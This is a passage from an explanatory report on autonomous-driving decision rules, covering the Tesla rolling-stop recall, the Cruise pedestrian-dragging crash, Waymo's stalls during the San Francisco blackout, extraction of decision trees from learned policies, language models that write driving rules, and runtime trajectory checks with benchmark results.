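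Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function, and on 20 January it decided to recall 53,822 cars. Finding the cause did not require a crash investigation. An update disabled the function.

That repair removes T1 and makes T2 unconditional, which changes the decision in one of the 64 situations. Tesla could therefore work out the effect of the update in advance. If a neural network had learned the same behavior from recordings of human drivers, its developers would have had no single item to remove. They would have had to retrain the network and test whether the behavior was gone.

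### Cruise's manoeuvre after a collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then drove forward with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

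After a collision, the car's software either pulled over out of traffic or stayed where it was. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on factors such as who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise blacked out the full list of responses in Exponent's analysis, but the choice that night was roughly between two rules:

- C1: IF the front of the car has hit a person THEN stop and stay there.
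- C2: IF the side of the car has hit a person THEN pull over in the outermost lane.

Both rules are defensible. A car that stays stopped in traffic after a glancing blow may cause a second crash, while a person hit by the front of the car may be lying under it.

Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's recordings:

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph |
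| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, with the car about 6.6 metres away |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

During the pull-over, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

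C2 fired because the software had placed her at the side of the car. Just before the impact, she was so close to the bumper that the lidar sensors used to locate her could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software had also stopped reliably classifying her as a pedestrian, but that made no difference, because the collision software treats everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a person. There was no equally effective precaution against a mistake about where the person was.

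The map was also wrong. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where a pull-over is supposed to end, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and drove on. With a correct map, C2 would probably have left the car where it was.

The car stopped when it did because her body was holding back a wheel. The software classified the mismatched wheel speeds as a malfunction and applied a rule meant for malfunctions. It had misjudged the situation again, but this time stopping was the right action. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

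### Could a check have found Cruise's fault?

Checking the rules alone would have revealed no errors. The software assigns every impact to the front, rear, left or right, so C1 and C2 never fire together. As far as the published description shows, every collision also gets a response.

An analyst can find the fault only if the model lets the recognised situation differ from the real one. Suppose the model contains both the person's true position and the software's estimate of it. The analyst asks a solver for a scene in which the car sets off with a person in front of it or underneath. If the two positions must always agree, C1 keeps the car still and no such scene exists. Once they can differ, the solver can return the San Francisco crash, in which the person is in front, the estimate is "side", and C2 fires.

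This counterexample is easy to produce and harder to act on, because almost any rule fails if its inputs can be arbitrarily wrong. Engineers have to decide which errors are likely enough to guard against. Koopman argues that the car had enough information for caution, since it had probably just struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her. In Koopman's view, it should have needed at least approval from a remote operator before moving. As a rule, this might read:

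C3: IF the car may have hit a person AND has no reliable estimate of where that person is THEN stay put until an operator approves.

The car paused for a twentieth of a second before it set off again. Operators were watching its video within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. C3 would have given them time to look, although it applies only if the software detects that its own estimate is poor.

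Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating by about 8 mph before the impact, while the pedestrian was walking across its lane. It accelerated because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or take other action as necessary. A simple rule against accelerating towards an occupied crosswalk would have applied here.

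Koopman thinks the car could have stopped before hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, but its own calculation supports Koopman. By that calculation, a braking command 0.78 seconds before the car hit her would have been early enough to prevent the collision, and the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that.

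### What Cruise's records showed, and to whom

Using the car's logs, Exponent traced the pull-over to the side-impact judgement, and that judgement to the blocked lidar view. It found no broken hardware and no software fault in the narrow sense, so each part had apparently worked as designed. Cruise spent about three weeks searching past drives and running simulations, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, which is too few to confirm the estimate, though a single crash can't refute it either.

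Outsiders had more trouble learning what had happened. The day after the crash, Cruise showed, or tried to show, regulators a video that included the dragging, but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that connection problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing the video properly. The firm did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

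Cruise recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles and stated that, with its update, the car would have remained stationary. Cruise did not explain in the recall report whether the update improved the estimate of the impact's location or made the rule more cautious. A new estimate helps only if it is right, whereas a more cautious rule would also cover some errors that nobody has foreseen.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records the end of the federal investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians in general. The data NHTSA examined included 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved collisions. NHTSA closed the case because the recall addressed the cars' behaviour after a collision and Cruise had stopped operating. The closure therefore doesn't establish that the cars had been careful enough.

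### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo (2026) added, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, that a car waits until it gets an answer. The behaviour can be written as:

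- W1: IF the traffic light is dark THEN treat the junction as a four-way stop.
- W2: IF the traffic light is dark AND the car is unsure THEN ask for confirmation and wait.

Waymo has not published whether this behaviour comes from hand-written rules, a learned policy or a mixture of the two.

Some traffic lights were out from about noon, and Waymo reports no notable trouble at them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above usual and the answers slowed. Cars stood waiting at junctions, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

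Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without help, or nearly two per car. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the count includes stops with other causes, such as congestion, so it overstates the effect of W2. For comparison, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

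In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because stopping new rides did not clear the cars already on the street.

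The city concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power failure. The surge in requests doesn't explain every incident, because firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge, found a Waymo car in the way.

### Why a check on one car would pass

W1 and W2 cover every dark signal, and when both apply, the car waits. A model checker could also test whether a waiting car eventually moves on. This property holds if the model assumes that every request gets an answer. It also held for most of the stops in San Francisco, where the cars eventually drove on. The stricter property that no car blocks a junction for more than, say, two minutes did not hold.

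Whether this stricter property holds depends on how many other cars are requesting help at the same time. Suppose 800 cars each drive for 40 minutes between requests, and an assistant needs 30 seconds to answer one. The cars send about 20 requests a minute, and ten assistants can answer 20 a minute, so they just about keep up. Eight assistants can answer only 16. A queue then grows until 160 cars are standing still, each waiting ten minutes, and the other 640 send only 16 requests a minute. Losing a fifth of the assistants has turned a short pause into a blockage, even though the cars and their rules are the same.

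These numbers are invented. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of Waymo's robotaxis were also blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to move while another car is still blocking it. Smith suggests that this is hard to fix if the system treats each car as independent. He also raises the possibility of lost communications, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage hit cellular networks. Waymo itself cites the backlog of requests.

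A model that could reveal the fault would need to include many cars, a limited number of assistants and a clock. It would have far more states than the Zenuity model, but a simple simulation of the queue would have been enough to expose the danger, provided an engineer had thought to simulate a blackout. Waymo writes that it introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

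One fix is a time limit: IF no answer arrives within a minute THEN proceed as at a four-way stop. This would keep traffic moving but send cars through the junctions they were unsure about. Pulling out of the lane to wait would avoid that problem, but leaving the lane automatically is also what harmed the pedestrian in the Cruise crash, so such a rule needs a condition that the space around the car is clear.

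Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests for remote help. It can now tell its cars that a region is blacked out, which no car could establish alone from one dark signal. A sudden rise in requests also alerts staff. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company analyses the demand for remote help and can increase the supply, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* The city has still asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and to have companies test them with local agencies.

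Waymo at first refused to disclose how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. It released the total three weeks later, but the city still lacked the locations and durations it would need to study the pattern. Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a ruling proposed that September in the same state proceeding, covers matters such as permits, exemptions and airports. Its listed issues do not include the causes of the blackout stalls.

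### Finding which part failed

An investigator can tell the three faults apart by replaying each decision with corrected facts. Tesla's software would still roll through the stop sign, so the rule has to change. If the Cruise software is given the pedestrian's real position, C1 replaces C2 and the car stays put. Waymo's cars correctly detected that the traffic lights were dark, and in a replay with one car and an available assistant, the car would wait only briefly. The blockage appears when the replay includes the rest of the fleet.

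Several events in 2026 would be worth replaying this way. On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). This looks like another fleet problem, since a battery reserve that is ample for one delayed car may not be enough when dozens hold one another up. The city's mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

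In November 2026, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo, which had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 service areas, then paused it throughout the United States, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The construction-zone encounters could involve any of the three faults: a car might have recognised the cones and still followed the painted lane, failed to recognise that the lane was closed, or stopped safely where a second and third robotaxi then stopped behind it. To find out which, an investigator would need the facts that each car held at the time, as well as a video of what it did.

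## Turning a learned driving policy into rules

Developers can't delete a single rule from a neural network, as Tesla did with its rolling stop, but they can train a simpler model to imitate the network, and then read and check that model. The usual choice is a decision tree, which puts each scene through a series of yes/no tests until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, that holds an action. A tiny driving tree might test whether a vehicle is less than 30 metres ahead and, if so, whether the left lane is clear. Each path from the first test to a leaf is a rule:

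- E1: IF no vehicle is within 30 metres ahead THEN keep speed.
- E2: IF a vehicle is within 30 metres ahead AND the left lane is clear THEN change left.
- E3: IF a vehicle is within 30 metres ahead AND the left lane is not clear THEN brake.

Every scene follows exactly one path through a decision tree, so the tree has no gaps or conflicts, and the ONCOCIN checker would report nothing. But like a default rule, the tree also gives the car an action in scenes unlike anything in the training data.

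The network provides the labels, whereas at Waterloo a human expert did, so the tree can also copy the network's mistakes.

### How VIPER builds a tree

The obvious method is to record the network driving and fit a tree to its decisions. Suppose the network always stays 40 metres behind other vehicles. A tree that copies it slightly wrongly may end up 10 metres behind one, where it has no examples to follow. VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, avoids this by letting the tree drive during training. It copies networks that come from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The steps are:

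1. Let the network drive several runs, and record each scene with the action it chose.
2. Give each recorded scene a weight, which is the difference between the total reward expected after the best action and after the worst.
3. Draw a training set from the records, picking scenes in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit a decision tree to this training set.
5. Let the tree drive. Label each scene it gets into with the action the network would have chosen, add these scenes to the records and return to step 2.
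6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in testing.

On an empty road, keeping speed might be worth 100 points and a pointless lane change 99, which gives a weight of 1. Behind a stalled truck, braking might be worth 100 points and keeping speed 0, which gives a weight of 100. The truck scene is then a hundred times as likely to enter the training set, so more of the tree's tests go to the decision that matters. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, while an older method without the weights needed 7,967.

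Bastani and colleagues also prove a limit on how much performance a weighted method like this can lose. The proof requires a type of learning algorithm that doesn't exist for decision trees, so it doesn't cover VIPER itself.

### A fault that the network did not have

None of VIPER's own experiments involved driving. A binary decision tree has one more leaf than it has tests, and each leaf gives one rule, so a tree with 769 nodes gives 385 rules.

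| Task | Nodes | Rules | Tree's score | Network's score | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 | 21 | decision stable near five game positions |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 16 | 250 | 250 | never loses, after a repair |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 2 | 200 | 200 | pole stays up for ten steps, in an approximate model |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 | none |

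In simplified Pong, a ball bounces around a box and a paddle guards the bottom. Bastani and colleagues used Z3, an SMT solver, to check whether a ball that starts in the upper half always gets back there. If it does, the same argument applies again after each return, as in the proof of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, so the paddle never misses.

The tree had played perfectly in testing, but Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The researchers added one condition at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this case, and Z3 then proved that no counterexample remained. Each Z3 check took less than five seconds.

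The original network did not have this fault, so the copying had introduced it. The network might have had other faults, but the researchers had no way to find out. A proof about a tree therefore applies to a car only if the tree drives it. If a company checked the tree but installed the network, the two might agree in 99% of scenes, but nobody would know whether the other 1% included the dangerous ones.

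Training the tree directly with reinforcement learning, rather than having it copy a network, removes the mismatch. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes trees trained this way. In driving scenarios, they matched the comparison methods or beat them by up to 33%.

### Overtaking with a proven tree

In *Can you trust your autonomous car?*, Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) applied tree extraction to driving because they wanted a policy that was both efficient and provably safe. They argue that hand-written rules have to be very cautious to be safe, while learned policies come without formal guarantees. The 21 interventions caused by the Waterloo engine's caution fit their point about hand-written rules.

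Fraunhofer IIS, the German research institute where the researchers worked, describes the task in *AI framework for autonomous systems*. A car has to overtake several vehicles, for example on a motorway, and choose the best moment to change lanes, although the vehicle ahead may also be about to overtake. The researchers first trained a network that had to keep a safe distance. They then extracted a tree from it using a version of VIPER with three additional safety measures. Finally, they wrote the tree, the movement of the vehicles and the definition of an accident as logical formulas, and used a solver to look for a case in which the tree's decisions lead to an accident, but it found none.

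A smaller, invented example shows how such a check works. A car is closing in on a slower vehicle that keeps a constant speed. The gap is *d* metres, and the closing speed is *r* metres per second, where *r* is at most 15. Once a second, the car applies a decision tree with a single test: IF *d* ≤ 20 THEN brake at 6 m/s², otherwise keep speed. In one second, keeping speed changes *d* to *d* − *r*. Braking changes *d* to *d* − *r* + 3 and *r* to *r* − 6.

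If the gap starts at more than 20 metres, no accident is possible within one second, because the gap shrinks by at most 15 metres. Over two seconds, the solver finds an accident. With *d* = 21 and *r* = 15, the car keeps its speed and the gap falls to 6 metres. The car then brakes, but it would still close another 12 metres in the next second. Raising the threshold to 34 metres prevents the accident for any car that starts with a larger gap, because the car has more than 19 metres left when it begins to brake and needs 18.75 metres to match the other vehicle's speed.

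These formulas are linear (no variable multiplies another), so they are easy for a solver to handle. The equations for a car that steers are more complicated, so Schmidt and colleagues proved safety for a linear approximation. Unlike Becker's models of movement, this approximation can err in either direction, so a real car might have an accident that is impossible in the model.

Schmidt and colleagues report that their tree is safer than the network it came from. This benefits a car that uses the tree, but it also means that the tree is not a faithful copy, so a proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network.

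*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) shows that no algorithm can settle the safety of every system that a decision tree controls, even if the system moves in the simplest way. An algorithm can settle the question if safety only has to be shown for a fixed period, but it may take a very long time. Solvers usually check only separate moments, so their guarantee is weaker for a system that moves continuously. If the moments are one second apart, a car closing on a truck at 30 metres per second could pass straight through it between two checks without the solver detecting a collision.

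### How far an input can move before the verdict changes

A tree compares measurements with fixed thresholds, so a small error can change its decision. If a vehicle is 31 metres ahead but the sensors measure 29, the car brakes or changes lane, although at the true distance E1 would have kept its speed. Robustness verification calculates how far the inputs can move before the outcome changes. This is easy for a single tree, because each leaf covers a box of input values and the program only has to find the nearest box with a different outcome. If reaching that box means changing one input by 2 and another by 1, the distance is 2, the larger change.

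In *Robustness Verification for Knowledge-Based Logic of Risky Driving Scenes*, Wang, Sprinkle and colleagues (2023) used this kind of check on models that classify crashes rather than drive. They gathered 72 public crash datasets and chose four US states. The models predict whether anyone was injured or killed from details such as the weather, the type of collision and the number of vehicles. In words, one rule extracted from the New York tree is: IF the record includes what a pedestrian or cyclist was doing, such as crossing or being in the roadway, THEN the crash caused injury or death.

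The readable rules come from single trees, but the robustness check was for ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees, so its results don't apply directly to the rules. In the table, "safe change" is the average distance within which the check guarantees that the prediction stays the same. "Maximum error" is the highest possible error rate if every input can shift by up to 0.3.

| State | Accuracy (tree) | Injury crashes found (tree) | Safe change (ensemble) | Maximum error (ensemble) |
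|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 70% | 19% | 0.51 | 49% |
| Maryland | 66% | 39% | 0.59 | 40% |
| New York | 75% | 21% | 0.23 | 77% |
| Washington | 78% | 29% | 0.56 | 44% |

The figures for maximum error are partly a product of the method. With a more thorough calculation, New York's fell from 77% to 32%.

The trees miss most of the crashes that hurt someone, and robustness doesn't help with that, since a model that always predicted "no injury" would be perfectly robust. The distances are also hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues coded categories as numbers. In their list of collision types, rear-end is 2, angle is 3 and head-on is 6. A distance of 0.59 doesn't correspond to any change in collision type, while mistakenly recording a rear-end collision as head-on changes the input by 4.

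Robustness is easier to interpret when the inputs are physical measurements, but it can still be poor. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) describes ensembles that detect vehicle collisions. One with 20 trees was correct about 90% of the time, but its answer remained correct under small input changes for only 49% of the test cases. Adding five trees raised this to 50% and increased the checking time from 56 to 286 seconds.

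### Rules that only a machine can read

The Atari Pong tree has 385 rules, more than the 330 that choose manoeuvres in the Waterloo engine. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can list the tests behind one of VIPER's decisions, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. An auditor explaining one crash needs only the path that the car's decision followed, but checking whether the car ever speeds up towards an occupied crosswalk means examining every path, a task better suited to a solver.

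People can also misread short rules. Another of the New York rules predicts injury when, among other conditions, at least two vehicles are involved and the traffic control is anything other than a flashing light or no control. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak supervision, with no police officer directing traffic, even though the rule's list of traffic controls includes police officers. The grouping may simply reflect the numbering, in which a flashing light is 0, no control is 1 and an officer is 2. A tree that tests whether the code is at least 2 puts the officer in the same group as the stop sign.

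The word "officer" has an agreed meaning, unlike the pixels or internal network features that a tree might test instead. The Atari Pong network worked from images, but Bastani and colleagues extracted the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle and gave those to the tree. A tree that used a camera image directly might contain the rule "IF pixel 41,207 is brighter than 0.6 THEN brake", and one that used a network's internal features might test whether feature 17 exceeds 0.3. A solver can process both rules, but nobody can express "a pedestrian is on the crossing" in terms of such pixels or features, so nobody can state the property to prove.

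*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that many recent methods therefore use a separate neural network to identify objects. The rules can then refer to pedestrians and vehicles again, but they rely on that network to detect a pedestrian, and the proof does not cover the network.

### Language models that write driving rules

A language model can write rules without copying a driving network. In *ADRD*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini three roles. A planner describes driving tactics in words, a coder turns them into a decision tree in Python, and a summariser reads reports of simulated collisions and decides whether the tactics or the code need correcting.

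They compared the result with DiLu, which consults a language model for every decision, and with a network trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the time each system drove before it crashed or the test ended, averaged over 20 simulated drives.

| Traffic | ADRD's tree | DiLu | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 4 lanes | 25.15 s | 23.00 s | 10.90 s |
| Hard, 5 lanes | 16.75 s | 16.00 s | 8.60 s |
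| Extreme, 6 lanes | 13.55 s | 10.10 s | 5.50 s |

ADRD's lead over DiLu is small except in the densest traffic, but its tree produces a decision in less than a millionth of a second. DiLu takes at least 12 seconds, and in that time a car travels about 250 metres even at the simulator's minimum speed of 20 metres per second. The drives were short partly because no policy could slow the car below that speed.

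In a separate comparison in lighter traffic, the trees had 49 to 65 nodes. They would be small enough for a solver to verify, given that the 31-node Pong tree took seconds, but Zeng and colleagues tested the rules only by simulation. The tree for the densest of these settings had a depth of 34, so even a single decision could be tedious to follow.

Language models can also repair existing driving software. *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this for Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. It finds the moment when the car broke a rule and an earlier moment when it came close, and sends pictures of both to GPT-4 Turbo. The model then writes a repair in a small rule language. One such rule is IF the car is entering a junction AND an obstacle is within 20 metres AND the light is green THEN cruise at 30 km/h until the car leaves the junction.

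Sun and colleagues tried this on eight scenarios in which Apollo nearly always failed, generating 20 repairs for each. The share that worked ranged from 15%, for a car stuck behind a stationary vehicle, to 100%, for running a red light and for speeding in fog or rain. A repair that worked prevented the violation every time they replayed its scenario. Each repair costs about 8 cents to generate, so even at a 15% success rate, a working one would cost about 53 cents on average. Developers have to test the repairs in the simulator to find one that works.

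The rule language's format guarantees that every repair is a valid program, but not that it makes sense. In one scenario, Apollo turned across oncoming traffic on a green light and crashed. One rule in the repair increased the distances to other vehicles, and the other changed where the car stops at a red light, which had nothing to do with the crash. A successful simulation can't show that a rule like this is unnecessary. Repairs for different incidents may also set the same distance to different values, and a consistency check could find these conflicts before the rules are used in a car.

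*Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) tests eight language-model variants on an inconsistent rule about when a lane-following autopilot operates safely. A fixed grammar again controls the form of the answers. The researchers judge the content by using expert ratings and comparing the rules with 198 labelled runs of the system. Such checks are necessary because, as *Reason--Imagine--Act* (2026) notes, driving decisions from language models often sound plausible but are physically unsafe in complex traffic.

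### Checking the network itself

Verification tools can also check a neural network directly, without extracting rules from it. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues compared the two approaches on Atari Pong by measuring how far the inputs could change before the decision changed. Checking the decision tree took less than three seconds for each of five game positions. Checking the network with Reluplex, then a leading tool for the task, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the positions and was unfinished after an hour for the fifth.

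Researchers have since worked on safety proofs for a network that drives a car straight along a highway, using the same logic as the machine-checked proof of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They found many counterexamples, which pointed to problems in the simulated environment used for training. Such proofs are possible because the network receives a few measurements, such as distances and speeds, and the car's motion follows simple equations.

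Cameras make the problem much harder. A survey by Mitra and colleagues lists the obstacles: networks with millions or billions of parameters, the complicated process by which a camera forms an image, and surroundings that are random and hard to describe. To prove that a car brakes for every pedestrian visible to its camera, someone would first have to define mathematically which images contain a pedestrian. Developers can avoid this by leaving the network unverified and having a separate program check each action it proposes, but that program also needs the pedestrian's location.

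## Rule checks around learned driving systems

In a runtime check, a learned policy proposes a trajectory several times a second, and a separate program tests each one against a list of conditions. The car follows the trajectory if it passes, and otherwise takes another proposal or falls back on a simple manoeuvre such as braking to a stop.

The checker can be far smaller than the policy. A condition such as "IF the planned sideways acceleration exceeds 4 m/s² at any point THEN reject the trajectory" takes a few lines of arithmetic to check, and engineers can prove that the program applies it correctly. The proof covers every trajectory that passes the check, regardless of which network proposed it.

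### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains why the company uses such a check. In a purely end-to-end system, a single network turns camera pixels into steering commands, so it is hard to find out how the network reached a decision. Waymo did not go back to a rule base, however. It considers the many specialised modules of the industry's early days unmaintainable at scale, and prefers a few large models that learn from data what is relevant. It has added an independent validation layer in the car, which tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

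The layer is also "AI-based", and Waymo lists reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI among its techniques. Waymo does not say which parts are learned, which affects what can be verified. If a network only estimates facts, such as whether a light is red, and a fixed program applies the law to them, engineers can prove that the program rejects every trajectory that runs a light the network has classified as red. If a network also decides whether to accept the trajectory, proving anything about the layer is difficult for the same reasons as proving it about the policy.

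The evidence for a learned checker therefore comes mostly from testing. As with Mobileye's two sensing systems, much depends on how often the checker and the policy are wrong together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the policy proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 10,000 hours. If the checker misses one in a hundred of these, one gets through every million hours. But if both networks learned from the same recordings, and the checker misses half of the policy's mistakes, one gets through every 20,000 hours. Waymo's description doesn't include the real rates.

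Waymo also has a learned "Critic", which looks for bad driving in simulations and on the road so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. The validation layer, by contrast, is meant to stop a bad trajectory before the car follows it.

### Two planners and one collision check

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, describe a research system from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with a much simpler check. Two planners each propose a trajectory:

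- PDM-Closed is rule-based. It tries five target speeds at three positions across the lane, simulates all 15 combinations and picks the one that scores best on traffic rules, progress and comfort.
- FlowDrive* is a neural network that generates trajectories, with some added processing to vary and select them.

The checker simulates the next two seconds, with all other road users keeping their current speed and direction. It rejects a trajectory if the car would cause a collision in that time. If both trajectories pass, a formula scores them on safety, progress and comfort, and the car follows the better one. If the scores tie, which happened in 52.6% of time steps, the car follows the network's proposal. If both trajectories fail, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

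The system records the planner and the reason for each rejection. An engineer can therefore see that the network's proposal was rejected because the system predicted a collision, but not why the network made that proposal.

Le Large and colleagues tested the parts separately in 1,118 simulated scenarios. Both planners normally have their own collision check, which works only below 5 metres per second and brakes about half as hard.

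| Configuration | Collisions the car caused | Scenarios with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its own check | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive* with its own check | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's check | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive* with Mosaic's check | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners with Mosaic's check | 16 | 17 |

The check prevents most of the avoidable collisions. Adding a second planner does not prevent any more of them, but it reduces the number of drives that fail completely, because the car has an alternative when one proposal is poor.

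### How rule-based and learned planners compare

The scenarios come from nuPlan, a benchmark that scores simulated drives from 0 to 100. Causing a collision or leaving the road can reduce a drive's score to zero. Much of the rest of the score depends on progress, comfort and keeping to the speed limit. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in one version and react to the car in another. A separate test called interPlan has 80 unusual scenarios, with crashed cars, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians.

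| Planner | Type | nuPlan, recorded traffic | nuPlan, reacting traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | simple car-following rules | 75.60 | 77.33 | 31.20 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 91.21 | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned | not reported | 93.8 | not reported |
| FlowDrive* | learned, with added processing | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | both | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

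Neither rule-based nor learned planners are clearly better on ordinary scenes. The rule-based PDM-Closed, from 2023, beats the purely learned FlowDrive by almost seven points when other traffic reacts to the car. But PDM-Closed loses to GIGAFLOW, which learned entirely by driving against copies of itself in simulation. Planners that combine rules and learning score highest.

On interPlan, the rule-based PDM-Closed outscores the learned FlowDrive, which doesn't fit the common view that rules fail in unfamiliar situations while networks adapt. Against FlowDrive*, PDM-Closed is stronger in medium and dense traffic and weaker with jaywalkers and parked vehicles. Mosaic gains most from having both planners, but its score of 54.10 is still poor. In the ten scenarios with crashed cars, each planner alone scores zero and Mosaic scores 29.80, equivalent to about three perfect drives out of ten.

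### Obeying traffic signs

Simulators built from recordings, like nuPlan's, usually leave out most traffic signs, so a planner can score well without obeying them. *TrafficSignBench* tests compliance with 34 signs in 5,800 scenes. The scenes are designed to encourage violations. For some signs, the forbidden road is the shortest way to the destination. A drive counts as a success only if the car obeys the sign and reaches the destination.

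Each planner drove once unchanged and once with explicit constraints, such as braking hard before a stop line. The constraints work like a runtime check that corrects an action instead of only rejecting it.

| Planner | Type | Success unchanged | Success with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rules | 7.2% | 76.9% |
| PPO | reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 77.4% |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 2.9% | 80.0% |
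| PlanT-2 | imitation of expert driving | 5.9% | 67.3% |

The unchanged planners had no explicit access to the sign rules, so their low scores are weak evidence about whether rules or learning work better. The rule-based IDM did about as badly as the networks because its rules cover following other vehicles, not signs. Anyone who reads IDM's rules can see this omission, but finding a similar one in a network requires a test like this one.

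The researchers also retrained PlanT-2 on successful drives by the constrained planners and gave it the signs as an input. Its success rate rose to 72.3%, compared with 67.3% for the same network with constraints. The constraints worked better for right of way (82.6%, compared with 57.2% after retraining), and retraining worked better for choosing a permitted route (58.4%, compared with 38.8% with constraints). A likely reason is that a constraint can easily make a car brake, but blocking a forbidden turn doesn't give the car a good alternative route.

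The retrained network obeyed the sign in 96.6% of the 5,800 drives, but in about a quarter of all drives it obeyed the sign and never reached its destination. When the researchers hid the signs' identity in a sample of 580 scenes, its success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, so it had learned to use the signs. A checker with the same sign data could in principle have caught many of the network's 198 violations. The benchmark gives every planner perfect information about the signs and mostly tests one rule at a time, so it doesn't test how planners handle misread signs or conflicts between rules.

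### When the stated decision doesn't match the motion

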